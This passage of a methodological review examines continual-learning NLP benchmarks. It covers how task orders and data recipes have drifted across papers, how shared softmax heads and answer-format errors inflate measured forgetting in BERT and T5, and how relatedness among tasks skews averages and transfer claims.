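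| DBpedia, Amazon, Yahoo, AG News | – | – | i | 1 | 1 |
| DBpedia, Amazon, AG News, Yahoo | – | – | ii | 2 | 2 |
| Yahoo, Amazon, AG News, DBpedia | – | – | iii | 3 | 3 |
| MNLI, CB, WiC, COPA, QQP, BoolQ, RTE, IMDB, Yelp, Amazon, SST-2, DBpedia, AG News, MultiRC, Yahoo | – | – | – | 8 | 4 |
| MultiRC, BoolQ, WiC, MNLI, CB, COPA, QQP, RTE, IMDB, SST-2, DBpedia, AG News, Yelp, Amazon, Yahoo | – | – | – | 9 | 5 |
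| Yelp, Amazon, MNLI, CB, COPA, QQP, RTE, IMDB, SST-2, DBpedia, AG News, Yahoo, MultiRC, BoolQ, WiC | – | – | – | 10 | 6 |

"Order 4" is a five-task sequence in two of these papers and a fifteen-task sequence in a third. In *Latent-LoRA* (2026), it is a different fifteen-task sequence, shown in the last row.

The renumbering has caused an error. Huang and colleagues listed the original four orders in reverse and moved the older scores to match. Razdaibiedina and colleagues adopted the new numbers but left the older scores in their original sequence. Their table therefore lists a score of 14.8 for unprotected fine-tuning on the order that begins with AG News and ends with DBpedia, when the original score was 4.5. The averages over the four orders are still right, but any comparison on a single order is wrong.

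The orders also vary less than one might expect from their number. In the three four-task orders, Amazon always comes second and AG News never comes first. The three fifteen-task orders share six consecutive pairs: MNLI then CB, COPA then QQP, RTE then IMDB, Yelp then Amazon, SST-2 then DBpedia, and DBpedia then AG News. Three independent shuffles of fifteen tasks would rarely share even one. Average results over these orders are therefore weak evidence of how a method would perform when, for example, Yelp and Amazon are far apart.

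### What papers call the standard benchmark

Razdaibiedina and colleagues report results on "two standard CL benchmarks", the four-dataset version for T5 and the five-dataset version for BERT. DBpedia has 224 training examples in the first, under the original recipe, and about 108,000 in the second. Their method scored 75.1 on the first and 77.9 on the second, but these scores are hardly comparable because the models, tasks and amounts of data differ.

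A later paper describes the T5 version as having 16 examples per task, but Qin and Joty used 16 per class. Taken literally, that description would leave DBpedia with barely one example per class.

Razdaibiedina and colleagues also changed both versions by giving their own model the task identity. Their BERT model has a separate classifier head for each task, so it never has to choose among all 33 classes, and there is no need to decide whether to merge Yelp and Amazon. The older BERT scores in the same table come from models that were not given the task identity at test time.

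In the O-LoRA paper, Wang and colleagues list five datasets for their "Standard CL Benchmark", but all three of their short task orders leave out Yelp. They also say they follow Qin and Joty's set-up, which would mean 528 training examples. But *Bilinear Optimization Divergence* (2026), which tests models on the files released with O-LoRA, trains on 29,000 examples (10,000 each from DBpedia and Yahoo Answers, 5,000 from Amazon and 4,000 from AG News). If these training sets come from the same release, O-LoRA's short benchmark has about 55 times as much training data as Qin and Joty's set-up. Three of the four numbers equal 1,000 per class, so the files probably follow the largest setting of Razdaibiedina and colleagues, with DBpedia cut from 14,000 examples to 10,000.

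Reproducing a score on "the standard benchmark" therefore requires the data files as well as the paper. A reader who correctly followed the paper alone could build a few-shot benchmark and get much lower scores.

### The recipes in 2026

In a sample of ten papers from April to November 2026, nine use one or both of the sequences from Wang and colleagues, or a close variant. The sample is small and not random, but it suggests that O-LoRA's sequences have largely replaced the older ones.

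Some of these papers copy the recipe almost unchanged. *TailLoR* (2026) and *CoDe-LoRA* (2026) keep the same orders and numbers. *CoDe-LoRA*, which uses T5 and Llama 2-7B, credits its written instructions to Qin and Joty, who used trained soft prompts instead, but the instructions end with O-LoRA's wording, "Choose one from the option". In *JumpLoRA*, Dragomir, Pintilie and colleagues (2026) repeat two errors from O-LoRA's list of datasets. They list IMDB under SuperGLUE, which doesn't include it, and call QQP's task "Paragraph Detection" instead of paraphrase detection.

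The most common change is to use a newer or larger model. *Bilinear Optimization Divergence* uses Qwen3-8B, and *ChainLoRA* (2026) runs the first four-task order on models of three sizes, the largest with 13 billion parameters. *ChainLoRA* also reports each task's score before training on it, which most earlier papers leave out. Several papers add a second benchmark with other kinds of tasks. For example, *CoDe-LoRA* adds TRACE, which includes code generation and mathematical reasoning.

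Other changes affect the scores directly. Dragomir and colleagues keep at most 500 test examples per class, following ELLA, another 2026 method. They also draw at most 1,000 examples per class for development, using 800 for training and 200 for validation. The cap on test examples cuts the AG News test set from 7,600 items to 2,000. At 85 per cent accuracy, this roughly doubles the standard error, from 0.4 points to 0.8. The cap doesn't change the CB and COPA test sets, which are already far below it.

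The cap also changes what a score means on datasets with unequal classes. On BoolQ, a model that always answers "yes" normally scores 62, but it would score 50 with 500 questions of each kind. On QQP, always giving the most common answer would score 50 instead of 63. Together with a small change on MNLI, these drops lower such a model's fifteen-task score by about two points. A method that had forgotten these tasks and gave one answer to everything would therefore look worse with the cap than without it.

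*Making LoRA Identifiable* (2026) lists the four standard datasets as DBpedia, AG News, Yahoo Answers and Amazon Polarity. Amazon Polarity has only two labels, positive and negative, instead of five star ratings. If this description is accurate, the benchmark is much easier, because models score up to about 98 per cent on the two-label version and 66 per cent on the five-star one. The swap would raise the highest realistic four-task average by about eight points. The paper's longer sequence leaves out Yelp, CB and COPA and adds ReCoRD, a SuperGLUE task that involves filling in a missing name in a news passage. That makes thirteen tasks, so its average isn't comparable with a fifteen-task one either.

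*SPACE-LoRA* (2026) trains on a long sequence of fifteen language tasks in a new order. The sequence starts with the five original datasets (AG News, Amazon, Yelp, DBpedia and Yahoo Answers) and ends with BoolQ. The original datasets are most exposed to forgetting in these first positions, whereas each of the three inherited orders has at least one of them in the last four places.

*Unifying Detection and Adaptation in Task-Free Continual Learning* (2026) keeps the inherited tasks but restores a condition from 2019, in which the training data arrive as a single stream of batches with no task names or boundaries marked. O-LoRA can't run under this condition without changes, because it relies on task boundaries to start new adapters.

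The tenth paper, *ICARE* (2026), is closer to the original BERT benchmark. It uses all five datasets, still merges the Yelp and Amazon labels, and adds part of 20 Newsgroups, a collection of online discussion posts. It takes 5,000 training and 1,000 test examples from each of the five original datasets, but keeps only five of DBpedia's fourteen classes and six of Yahoo's ten. Having fewer classes should make DBpedia and Yahoo easier to classify, so a higher score than in the 2019 or 2021 papers would not by itself be evidence of a better method.

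## Classifier heads, label words and hidden task identity

De Masson d'Autume and colleagues gave their BERT model a single classifier head for all five datasets. A softmax function turns the head's class scores into probabilities that add up to 1. In training, each text has one correct class, and every other class counts as wrong, including those from datasets the model learned earlier. Using a single head in this way accounts for much of the forgetting measured on the benchmark. Text generators such as T5 have a similar problem.

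### One softmax over every class

Some texts fit several labels. For example, a news article can be about politics and also negative in tone (Hussain, Holla and colleagues, 2021, *Towards a robust experimental framework and benchmark for lifelong language learning*).

Suppose a model has learned the labels "negative" and "positive" from reviews and is now training on news articles labelled "politics" or "sport". One article, about a minister's resignation, is labelled "politics". A class with score z has probability p, equal to exp(z) divided by the sum of exp(z) over all four classes. The training loss is −log p for the correct class. The gradient of the loss with respect to each score is p − t, where t is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and training moves each score against its gradient. The numbers below are invented, and the step size of 1 is unrealistically large.

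| Class | Score before | Probability | Gradient | Score after one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 2.0 | 0.61 | +0.61 | 1.39 |
| Positive | 0.0 | 0.08 | +0.08 | −0.08 |
| Politics | 1.0 | 0.22 | −0.78 | 1.78 |
| Sport | 0.0 | 0.08 | +0.08 | −0.08 |

"Negative" gets the largest cut, although it describes the article correctly.

The cut in the "negative" score carries over to reviews because a class score is the dot product of the text's representation and the class's vector. The training step moves the "negative" vector away from the article's representation and the "politics" vector towards it. Suppose the article and a bad restaurant review have representations of length 1 whose dot product is 0.9. The review's score for "negative" then falls by 0.55 and its score for "politics" rises by 0.70. If "negative" was ahead by 1.2, the model now labels the review "politics".

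With a separate head for each task, the softmax would cover only "politics" and "sport". Their gradients would be −0.27 and +0.27, and the sentiment vectors would not change. The model could still forget, but only because the encoder would still change.

The size of the push on an old class equals the probability the model assigns to that class, so the push is largest when a new dataset begins and fades once the model has stopped predicting the old classes.

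### The 38-class experiment

Hussain and colleagues looked for this pattern in the five-dataset benchmark. They kept all 38 labels separate and trained BERT on 10,000 examples each of Yelp, AG News, DBpedia, Amazon and Yahoo Answers, in that order, recording the gradients on the classifier head. The gradients on the current dataset's classes varied, then became uniform when the next dataset began. Accuracy on earlier tasks fell most just after each switch.

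Hussain and colleagues then gave each task its own head and trained on 115,000 examples per dataset in the same order, with five random seeds. Average accuracy was 72.68 per cent, close to the 73.7 per cent that de Masson d'Autume and colleagues had reported for multitask training. In the 2019 paper, BERT with a shared head and no protection against forgetting had scored 14.8 per cent on this order. Hussain and colleagues concluded that almost all of the forgetting in this benchmark seems to come from the experimental set-up.

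The size of the effect is convincing, but a separate BERT model for each task is a fairer comparison than the multitask model, which scored 73.7. The multitask model had to choose among all the classes, while the model with separate heads chose among at most fourteen. Separate BERT models scored 73.9 in the experiments of Razdaibiedina and colleagues, so the gap is still only about one point.

Hussain and colleagues' explanation is less convincing. They blame incomplete labels, such as the missing "negative" on the political article, but multitask training uses the same incomplete labels and still reaches 73.7. News items lower the score for "negative" there too, but the reviews mixed in with them raise it again. In van de Ven and colleagues' digit experiment, every image had only one correct class, yet a network with no protection against forgetting still fell to 19.9 per cent in the class-incremental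 setting. So the damage seems to come mainly from the absence of old examples, and the shared softmax makes it happen very quickly.

Knowing the task identity does not always prevent forgetting. In *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Task-Incremental Continual Learning with Adaptive Classification Criterion*, Luo, Lin and colleagues (2023) trained RoBERTa on sequences of four or six tasks, including AG News, Yelp and several sentence-pair tasks. The task identity was available at test time, but training without protection against forgetting averaged 48.6 to 59.4 per cent across six orders, compared with about 83 per cent for joint training. Unlike Hussain and colleagues, they made ten passes over each task instead of one, and their tasks had less in common. Hussain and colleagues' finding therefore applies to the five-dataset benchmark and may not extend to other sequences.

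### The labels trick and the case for class-incremental testing

Hussain and colleagues also object that the benchmark reveals the task identity during training. If no two datasets share labels, a batch labelled "politics" and "sport" can only come from the news dataset. Zeno, Golan and colleagues (2018), in *Task Agnostic Continual Learning Using Online Variational Bayes*, had used this in what they called the "labels trick". They computed the loss only over the classes present in the current batch, so the vectors of all other classes received no gradient. On the split-digit benchmark, this raised average accuracy from about 20 to about 50 per cent for every method they tried, without using any new information.

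A batch of eight texts cannot contain all fourteen DBpedia classes, so on text datasets it would make sense to collect each task's labels over several batches before applying the trick.

Defenders of class-incremental testing can reply that the labels in a training batch give no information about a test item. *Continuum* (2021), which presents a software library for building continual learning experiments, distinguishes task labels given during training from those given at test time, and describes the training labels as implicit in incremental learning. Separate heads need both kinds of label. By using separate heads at test time, Hussain and colleagues changed the setting from class-incremental to task-incremental, which removed the part of the problem that the original benchmark was meant to test.

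The digit results support this reply. Even with the labels trick, accuracy stays near 50 per cent, compared with about 98 per cent when a network trains on all ten digits together. Zeno and colleagues attribute the remaining error to predicting the wrong task, a problem that anyone who wants one classifier for all ten digits needs solved.

The reply is weaker for text. *Continuum* treats a test-time task label as strictly necessary only if the model needs context to know which task to solve. Text models can need that context because, as Luo and colleagues note, the same input can have different correct labels under different tasks. For example, the right label for an article might be "politics" if the task is topic classification and "negative" if it is sentiment classification. In the five-dataset benchmark, a model can usually infer the task by recognising the source, since restaurant reviews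 don't read like encyclopedia entries. Its score then depends partly on how well it recognises datasets, which is useful in some applications and irrelevant in others.

Which classes compete during training is a separate choice from which classes the model may choose from at test time. The accuracies below are for training without protection against forgetting and come from several papers with different networks, so only the large differences mean much.

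| Classes compared in training | Classes allowed at test time | Split digits, % | Five text datasets, one order, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | All | About 20 | 14.8 |
| Current task's | All | About 50 | Not reported |
| Current task's | Correct task's | About 84 | 72.7 |

The missing figure would show how much of the 58-point gain on text comes from the change in training and how much from revealing the task at test time. The closest evidence is from *Learn or Recall?* (Zheng, Qiu and Ma, 2023), which trained the language model Pythia-410m, fitted with a classifier, on AG News, DBpedia and Yahoo Answers, and made it choose among all the classes at test time. The classifier scored classes by the angle between vectors, so a long vector alone couldn't give a class the highest score.

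| What they froze | Final average accuracy, % |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.89 |
| The language model | 17.13 |
| The class vectors of earlier tasks | 50.96 |
| Both | 53.18 |

Protecting the language model made almost no difference, while protecting the old class vectors added 34 points, so most of the loss was in the classifier. This fits the earlier finding in *Can BERT Refrain from Forgetting on Sequential Tasks?* (Tao, Feng and Zhao, 2023) that BERT's internal representations of earlier tasks stay useful with little or no replay. The best variant without replay reached 70.56, but it reserved outputs for future classes and so needed to know the number of tasks in advance. Some of the remaining errors may be unavoidable because the "Sci/Tech" class in AG News overlaps with "Computers & Internet" in Yahoo Answers.

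The choice of head can also determine which methods appear to work. In *Regularization Shortcomings for Continual Learning* (2019), which uses image data, regularization methods clearly beat plain fine-tuning when each task had its own head and the task was known, but were ineffective with a single head and no task label. Papers also don't always make clear which setup they mean by "class-incremental". Van de Ven and colleagues define the setting by the information available to the model at test time, whereas *Heads collapse, features stay* (2025) distinguishes it from the task-incremental setting by whether the training error depends on all outputs or only the current task's.

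### Prompts that give away the task

Text generators have no classifier head to choose, so the task identity has to come from another source, such as the prompt. O-LoRA's prompts include a question and a list of permitted answers, which can reveal the task, although Wang and colleagues state that O-LoRA predicts a label "without knowing which task it belongs to".

In their four-dataset sequences, this list always identifies the dataset because no two datasets share labels. In the fifteen-dataset sequences, a few pairs would share both the question and the answers: Yelp and Amazon, IMDB and SST-2, and, if they use the same label words, MNLI and CB. Even then, the model has everything it needs to pick the right set of answers.

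Under the definitions of van de Ven and colleagues, this is the task-incremental setting, with the task identity given in words instead of as a number. It is still harder than using separate heads, which make it impossible to answer "sports" to a yes-or-no question. O-LoRA's model can write anything, so it has to use the list of labels correctly.

Wang and colleagues' claim is accurate in a narrower sense. Progressive Prompts needs the task identity to select which stored prompts to load, while O-LoRA keeps all its adapters active for every input. Their table comparing methods is easy to misread on this point because, according to the caption, a tick means that the task identity is available at test time, but the ticks mark methods that can work without it.

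Giving the model the question is realistic because people normally tell a language model what they want. Hussain and colleagues also allow task descriptions in their proposed benchmark, but they vary the wording so that a model can't memorise a phrase as a task label. Wang and colleagues use one fixed wording for each kind of question. Testing the trained model with reworded questions, or without the list of answers, would show how much it relies on the original wording or the list.

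O-LoRA's 75.8 on the four-dataset benchmark isn't directly comparable to IDBR's 76.3 on the five-dataset one, because IDBR received only the text and had to choose among 33 classes. The two results also differ in the model and the number of datasets used.

### Scores below chance

Wang and colleagues also trained a single LoRA adapter on the fifteen datasets in sequence, with no protection against forgetting. It averaged 2.3, 0.6 and 1.9 per cent in the three orders, a mean of 1.6 per cent, whereas always giving each dataset's most common label would score about 40 per cent.

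The tester compares the model's written answer with the correct label word. If the correct answer is "true", then "yes", "positive" and "sports" all score zero, even if the model can still tell a true statement from a false one.

However, forgetting can't fully explain the 1.6. In the order that averaged 0.6 over fifteen tasks, the fifteen accuracies add up to about 9. That order ended with Yahoo Answers, so the model scored at most about 9 per cent on the task it had just been trained on, slightly below the 10 per cent expected from guessing among ten topics. The order that averaged 1.9 ended with WiC, where accuracy can't have exceeded about 29 per cent and guessing gives 50. No training followed either task, so forgetting can't have caused these low scores.

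The difference between 1.6 and O-LoRA's 69.6 doesn't measure how much forgetting O-LoRA prevents. The 1.6 means that either the training run failed or the model wrote answers that the scoring didn't accept. In the same experiments, adding a new adapter for each task, also with no protection against forgetting, gave an average of 61.2.

The 7.4 per cent average for sequentially fine-tuning all of T5-large's parameters is easier to explain. Over fifteen tasks, it amounts to 111 points in total. If the model scored about 70 on Yahoo Answers at the end of a sequence, the other fourteen tasks would average about 3 per cent, as one would expect if it answered nearly every question with a Yahoo topic.

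### Why BERT seems to forget less than T5

Razdaibiedina and colleagues tested both kinds of model on the same fifteen tasks. The scores below are averages over three task orders, with 1,000 training examples per class.

| Training | T5-large | BERT-base |
|---|---|---|
| Separate model for each task | 78.1 | 63.1 |
| Sequential fine-tuning | 7.4 | 41.7 |
| Sequential fine-tuning with replay | 54.4 | 49.6 |
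| Separate soft prompt for each task, model frozen | 77.0 | 67.2 |
| One soft prompt trained on all tasks in turn, model frozen | 10.9 | 59.5 |

T5 does better than BERT when each task is learned separately, but sequential fine-tuning lowers T5's score by 71 points and BERT's by only 21. This gap more likely comes from a difference in how the two models answer than from BERT being much more resistant to forgetting. T5 writes label words, while BERT, as the paper describes it, has a separate linear head for each task.

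That description opens with "In BERT experiments" but also mentions prompt embeddings, so it doesn't clearly cover the sequential fine-tuning baseline. The baseline's score of 41.7 suggests that it does. With one shared head for all sixty classes, a model that remembered only its last task would average about 5 per cent. BERT with a shared head averaged 18.4 on five tasks, and tripling the number of tasks is unlikely to have raised that to 41.7. With separate heads, always predicting each dataset's most common label would average about 34, which is most of the 41.7.

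The last row of the table is the most informative because the language model was frozen and only a soft prompt changed, so T5 can't have lost anything it learned in pretraining. Its average still fell to 10.9. The prompt may have lost the skills stored in it, but a prompt that makes T5 output the wrong words would give the same result. BERT, trained in the same way except for its heads, fell only from 67.2 to 59.5.

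The type of output also changes how useful replay appears. Replay adds 47 points for T5 and 8 for BERT, perhaps because a few old examples may be enough to get T5 to produce the right label words again, while BERT's separate heads avoid that problem. Going from 20 to 1,000 examples per class lowers T5's sequential score from 9.7 to 7.4 but raises BERT's from 31.3 to 41.7.

### Wrong words or lost ability

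Since 2025, several groups have tried to distinguish answers in the wrong format from a real loss of ability. In *SEFE*, Chen, Cong and colleagues (2025) call these "superficial" and "essential" forgetting. They trained a model that handles images and text on eight tasks in sequence and scored its answers by exact match. In a typical superficial error, the model wrote out the content of an option when a multiple-choice question asked for its letter, because a task it learned later had required answers in words.

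They then converted 20 per cent of each task's training data into four other answer styles, such as yes-or-no and multiple-choice, and repeated the training. ScienceQA is a set of multiple-choice science questions.

| Method | ScienceQA, original data | ScienceQA, mixed styles | All eight tasks, original data | All eight tasks, mixed styles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 2.95 | 74.50 | 35.45 | 52.85 |
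| LoRA | 54.05 | 74.45 | 41.59 | 47.88 |
| O-LoRA | 75.40 | 75.20 | 51.87 | 52.57 |

On the original data, O-LoRA beat full fine-tuning by 16 points on average. With mixed answer styles, the lead disappeared, which suggests that much of O-LoRA's advantage here came from preserving the answer format. The comparison is imperfect because a larger model wrote many of the converted questions and may have added useful information. Mixing styles also lowered O-LoRA's accuracy on a task about text in images from 61.20 to 35.05.

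Another approach is to keep the trained model and change only how it has to answer. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) studied models trained to reason in Greek, whose commonsense accuracy appeared to fall across twelve experimental conditions. When the same questions required an answer in a constrained format, the apparent loss became a gain of 1.7 percentage points.

A model can also appear to lose an ability when the question format stays the same. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) taught a model facts about 100,000 invented people, trained it to answer questions about them, and then trained it on 20,000 new people using the same question format. Accuracy on the original people fell from nearly 100 per cent to about 10 per cent within 150 training steps. They then retrained the model briefly on half of the original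 people and tested it on the other half. Accuracy returned to nearly 100 per cent, or to 96 per cent if they delayed this retraining until the end of training on the new people. The retraining data contained nothing about the people in the test, so the model must have kept those facts.

This recovery test is harder to interpret on datasets such as AG News, because training on half of AG News teaches a model to classify the other half whether or not it retained anything from earlier training. A fair version would give the original pretrained model the same brief retraining and count only the difference between the two models' scores.

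*When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye et al., 2026) offers an explanation for such losses. In its simplified model, the inputs for any two facts overlap by an amount α, much like the article and the review with a dot product of 0.9. Training on new facts moves the internal state of every old fact by α times the average error on the new ones. If the new answers all lie in one half of the vocabulary, these errors point the same way and push every output towards that half. Old facts with answers in the other half become inaccessible, though the model still ranks most of their correct answers first within that half. When the new answers came from the whole vocabulary, the errors largely cancelled out and only slow forgetting remained.

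Recall of the hidden facts partly recovered as training on the new facts continued, then began a slower, lasting decline. So measured forgetting can depend on when training stops. Classification datasets should be an extreme case of concentrated answers, since every answer in AG News is one of four labels, but Palit and colleagues worked with facts and didn't test this.

*Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) describes training a model on twenty facts in turn and then examining 327 wrong answers about facts it seemed to have forgotten. In 68.8 per cent of these answers, the model used content from a fact it had learned later. The forgotten facts kept a median of 69 per cent of the log-probability gain from their original training, so the model still gave them a higher probability than before that training, but not high enough to produce them as answers.

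On the text benchmarks, the simplest check is to count answers that aren't on the permitted list. A tester can also compare the probabilities of the permitted answers alone. Suppose a model answers a BoolQ question with "sports", giving it a probability of 0.60, "true" 0.03 and "false" 0.01. Exact match scores this as wrong. Among the permitted answers, "true" is the most probable, so the item is scored as correct if the passage supports "true". Restricting the answers gives the model the same help as a separate head, and on the fifteen-dataset benchmark it raises the score of a model that has forgotten everything from near zero to as much as 40. A restricted score of 45 would therefore be weak evidence of memory, even if the exact-match score was 7.

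## How relatedness among the chosen tasks changes results

The fifteen-dataset benchmark has fifteen tasks but tests only about seven skills.

| Skill | Datasets |
|---|---|
| Sentiment | Yelp, Amazon, IMDB, SST-2 |
| Topic | AG News, DBpedia, Yahoo Answers |
| Inference | MNLI, RTE, CB |
| Questions about a passage | BoolQ, MultiRC |
| Paraphrase | QQP |
| Word sense | WiC |
| Cause and effect | COPA |

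The exact number depends on how the tasks are grouped. Razdaibiedina and colleagues class Yahoo Answers as question answering, but the model has to name a question's topic, much as it does with news items. In the grouping above, sentiment, topic and inference make up ten of the fifteen tasks, and so two-thirds of the weight in the average.

This weighting can decide which method ranks first. Suppose a new method gains 3 points on each sentiment dataset, loses 3 on QQP, WiC and COPA, and scores the same on the rest. Its average over the fifteen tasks rises by 0.2 points. If scores are averaged within each skill first and then across the seven skills, its average falls by 0.9 points.

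### Retention and relearning

Related tasks also make forgetting harder to see. Suppose a model scores 60 on Amazon just after learning it, 5 after training on Yahoo Answers, and 58 after training on Yelp. Backward transfer for Amazon is −2, which looks like near-perfect retention even though the model had stopped performing the task until training on Yelp restored its performance. These numbers are invented, but they follow the pattern that de Masson d'Autume and colleagues found on Amazon when Yelp came last instead of Yahoo Answers.

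Training on Yelp can help a model classify Amazon reviews because both datasets pair reviews with star ratings. A model that learns to give one star to an angry restaurant review will probably do the same for an angry product review. Training on similar text with different labels could instead hurt performance by teaching the model to give new answers to familiar-looking texts.

In any task order, training on a later task can refresh a related earlier one. Only the last dataset for each skill has no related task after it, so in the fifteen-task benchmark, which covers seven skills, eight tasks are always followed by a related one. WiC and COPA never are, so their final scores are a cleaner test of retention. In the five-dataset benchmark, which covers only sentiment and topic, three tasks are always followed by a related one.

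One way to separate retention from relearning is to train a second copy of the model on the same task sequence with Amazon left out, then test it on Amazon. If that copy also scores 58, the first model's 58 is no evidence that it retained anything from its Amazon training.

### Transfer between related pairs

Razdaibiedina and colleagues tested how much training on one dataset helps with a related later one. They froze T5-large, trained a 50-token soft prompt on the first dataset, froze that too, and trained a second 50-token prompt on the second dataset. For comparison, they trained a single 100-token prompt on the second dataset alone. They tested three pairs of datasets in both orders, including QQP with MRPC, another paraphrase dataset. Each table cell gives the score on the second dataset, first without and then with the earlier dataset.

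| First → second dataset | 5 examples per class | 20 examples per class | All data |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB → SST-2 | 58.2 → 84.4 | 85.0 → 91.4 | 93.6 → 95.8 |
| SST-2 → IMDB | 61.1 → 91.2 | 93.4 → 93.2 | 93.1 → 93.3 |
| Amazon → Yelp | 26.2 → 27.3 | 50.2 → 52.5 | 61.2 → 63.5 |
| Yelp → Amazon | 24.2 → 29.7 | 37.8 → 54.9 | 58.2 → 59.0 |
| MRPC → QQP | 88.4 → 92.0 | 88.6 → 89.4 | 91.1 → 90.9 |
| QQP → MRPC | 86.9 → 84.3 | 84.8 → 85.2 | 84.6 → 85.0 |
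| Average | 57.5 → 68.2 | 73.3 → 77.8 | 80.3 → 81.2 |

The most striking gain is the 30 points on IMDB with five examples per class. But a prompt trained on IMDB alone reaches 93.4 with 20 examples per class, so transfer from SST-2 saved labelling about thirty film reviews. That saving matters much more where labels are scarce than on a benchmark with 1,000 examples per class.

A few pairs also account for most of the average gain. The two film-review rows contribute 88 per cent of the total at five examples per class, and Yelp → Amazon contributes 64 per cent at twenty. The paraphrase pairs had little room to improve, since T5 scored 88.4 on QQP with only ten question pairs and had probably learned most of what the task requires beforehand.

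The experiment has no unrelated pairs, so it is hard to tell what causes the gains. Training on almost any classification dataset might teach T5 to reply with a single label word, and with ten examples, learning that format could be a large part of the task. Training on DBpedia and then IMDB would show how much of the 30 points comes from sentiment.

In a second experiment with a broader mix of earlier tasks, Razdaibiedina and colleagues trained prompts on six GLUE tasks, then added a new prompt for each SuperGLUE task, using the full training sets. The SuperGLUE score rose from 74.5 to 77.2, each with a reported spread of about 2 points. RTE is in both GLUE and SuperGLUE, so if it was one of the six GLUE tasks, one of the transfers was from RTE to itself.

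On the fifteen-task sequence, Progressive Prompts beats separate prompts by 6.4 points with 20 examples per class, 3.5 with 200 and 2.5 with 1,000. Neither method changes an old prompt, so the gap can't come from reduced forgetting. Transfer between related tasks is a plausible cause, especially as the Amazon prompt attends heavily to the Yelp prompt and the SST-2 prompt to the IMDB one. But by the last task, Progressive Prompts also uses 150 prompt tokens, while separate prompts use 10. The experiment on pairs removed this difference. Claims of forward transfer on this benchmark are therefore most convincing for small training sets and related tasks, and the results are little evidence of whether learning DBpedia helps with WiC.

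### One task in five genres, or five tasks

Hussain and colleagues compared whole task sequences that differed in how related their tasks were. They converted every dataset to the same format, in which BERT reads a text and a statement about it, such as "It is a contradiction", and decides whether the statement is true. The model made a single pass over 10,000 examples from each dataset, without being explicitly told which task each example belonged to.

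One sequence used the familiar five datasets, and another used five genres of MNLI (fiction, government documents, articles from the magazine Slate, telephone conversations and travel guides). Forgetting was negligible on the MNLI genres but not on the five datasets. Hussain and colleagues attribute this difference to the MNLI sequence keeping the same task throughout and changing only the kind of text.

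That explanation is plausible, but two details weaken it. MNLI is not on their list of ten datasets that BERT learns well when trained on each alone, and a model that learns less has less to forget. Keeping the task constant also didn't always keep forgetting low. When they varied the language instead of the genre, forgetting was negligible for labelling parts of speech, but they don't report the same for labelling names of people and places, which they describe as more specific to each language.

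They also found less forgetting in a sequence of ten datasets than in one of five, and suggest that related but diverse tasks may help. The longer sequence included three topic datasets and two sentiment ones. But they chose the hardest of the 120 possible orders for the shorter sequence and a random order for the longer one. The longer sequence's extra datasets include DBpedia and AG News, on which BERT scores very highly. The gap to multitask training was about the same in both sequences. So adding related tasks can make a long sequence look easier, but this comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from relatedness.

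### Near-domain and far-domain benchmarks

Some papers now sort benchmarks by how similar their tasks are. Following an earlier paper, Wang, Adel and colleagues (2024, not the O-LoRA team) use two "near-domain" benchmarks and one "far-domain" benchmark, the five-dataset one, in *Rehearsal-Free Modular and Compositional Continual Learning for Language Models*. The near-domain benchmarks are Web of Science, in which a model sorts research papers into subfields within seven academic fields, and AfriSenti, which covers sentiment analysis in twelve African languages.

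MoCL trains a separate module for each task and combines it with the earlier modules, giving more weight to modules whose training data resembles the input text. Progressive Prompts attaches all earlier prompts, whether or not they are relevant. In the results below, the models receive the task identity. A prefix is a set of trainable vectors similar to a soft prompt. AfriSenti scores are F1, and the rest are accuracies.

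| Benchmark | Same labels in every task? | Separate module per task | One prefix, trained in sequence | Progressive Prompts | MoCL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web of Science (near) | No | 82.8 | 53.9 | 89.9 | 90.6 |
| AfriSenti (near) | Yes | 52.4 | 49.1 | 49.1 | 56.8 |
| Five datasets, BERT (far) | Yelp and Amazon only | 79.0 | 66.5 | 77.9 | 79.4 |
| Four datasets, T5 (far) | No | 75.1 | 27.2 | 75.1 | 75.9 |

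Sharing modules helps more on the near-domain benchmarks. MoCL beats separate modules by 7.8 and 4.4 points on these, but by less than a point on the far-domain benchmarks. Progressive Prompts beats separate modules by 7 points on Web of Science but trails them by 3 on AfriSenti, probably because some of the languages interfere with one another. Testing it only on Web of Science would make reusing every earlier prompt look like a good idea.

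"Near" tasks are not always easy to retain, however. A single prefix with no protection against forgetting ends 29 points behind separate modules on Web of Science, but only 3 behind on AfriSenti. It does better on the "far" five datasets with BERT than on Web of Science. Shared labels may explain this better than similarity of subject, since AfriSenti uses the same sentiment labels in every language, while each academic field in Web of Science has its own subfields. The term "far" is also questionable for a benchmark that includes both Yelp and Amazon reviews.

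Near-duplicate tasks cause a different problem when the model isn't told the task identity. MoCL must then weight its modules using the text alone. Over four task orders with BERT, its accuracy falls by an average of 15.6 points on Amazon and 2.2 on Yelp. In the order that begins with AG News, accuracy on Amazon falls from 61.7 to 39.1. Amazon accounts for more than half of the total loss across the five datasets, probably because MoCL mistakes many Amazon reviews for Yelp reviews. Their similarity helps a shared model regain performance on Amazon when it trains on Yelp, but it hurts a method that has to tell the two datasets apart.

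### Measuring similarity

Researchers label tasks "near" or "far" by judgement. Theoretical studies measure similarity directly, in models simple enough to analyse, and find that forgetting doesn't always fall as similarity rises. *Continual Learning in the Teacher-Student Setup* (2021) separates similarity of features (what the network must detect in the input) from similarity of readout (how it must turn those features into an answer). When one kind is held fixed, forgetting typically peaks at an intermediate level of the other.

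Text tasks may interfere with each other most when they are moderately similar, using the same features but needing different answers, as with the overlapping technology classes of AG News and Yahoo Answers. Unrelated tasks may interfere less because they use different features, and nearly identical tasks because they need the same answers. This is an intuition carried over from other settings, not a measured result for text.

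Two later analyses add qualifications:

- In *Theory on Forgetting and Generalization of Continual Learning* (2023), greater similarity always lowers the overall error but can increase forgetting. With two tasks, more similar ones cause less forgetting. In a four-task example, making the first two tasks less alike reduces it.
- *The Joint Effect of Task Similarity and Overparameterization on Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) finds that the answer depends on how many parameters the model has relative to what the data require. In a model with barely enough, the least similar tasks are the hardest.

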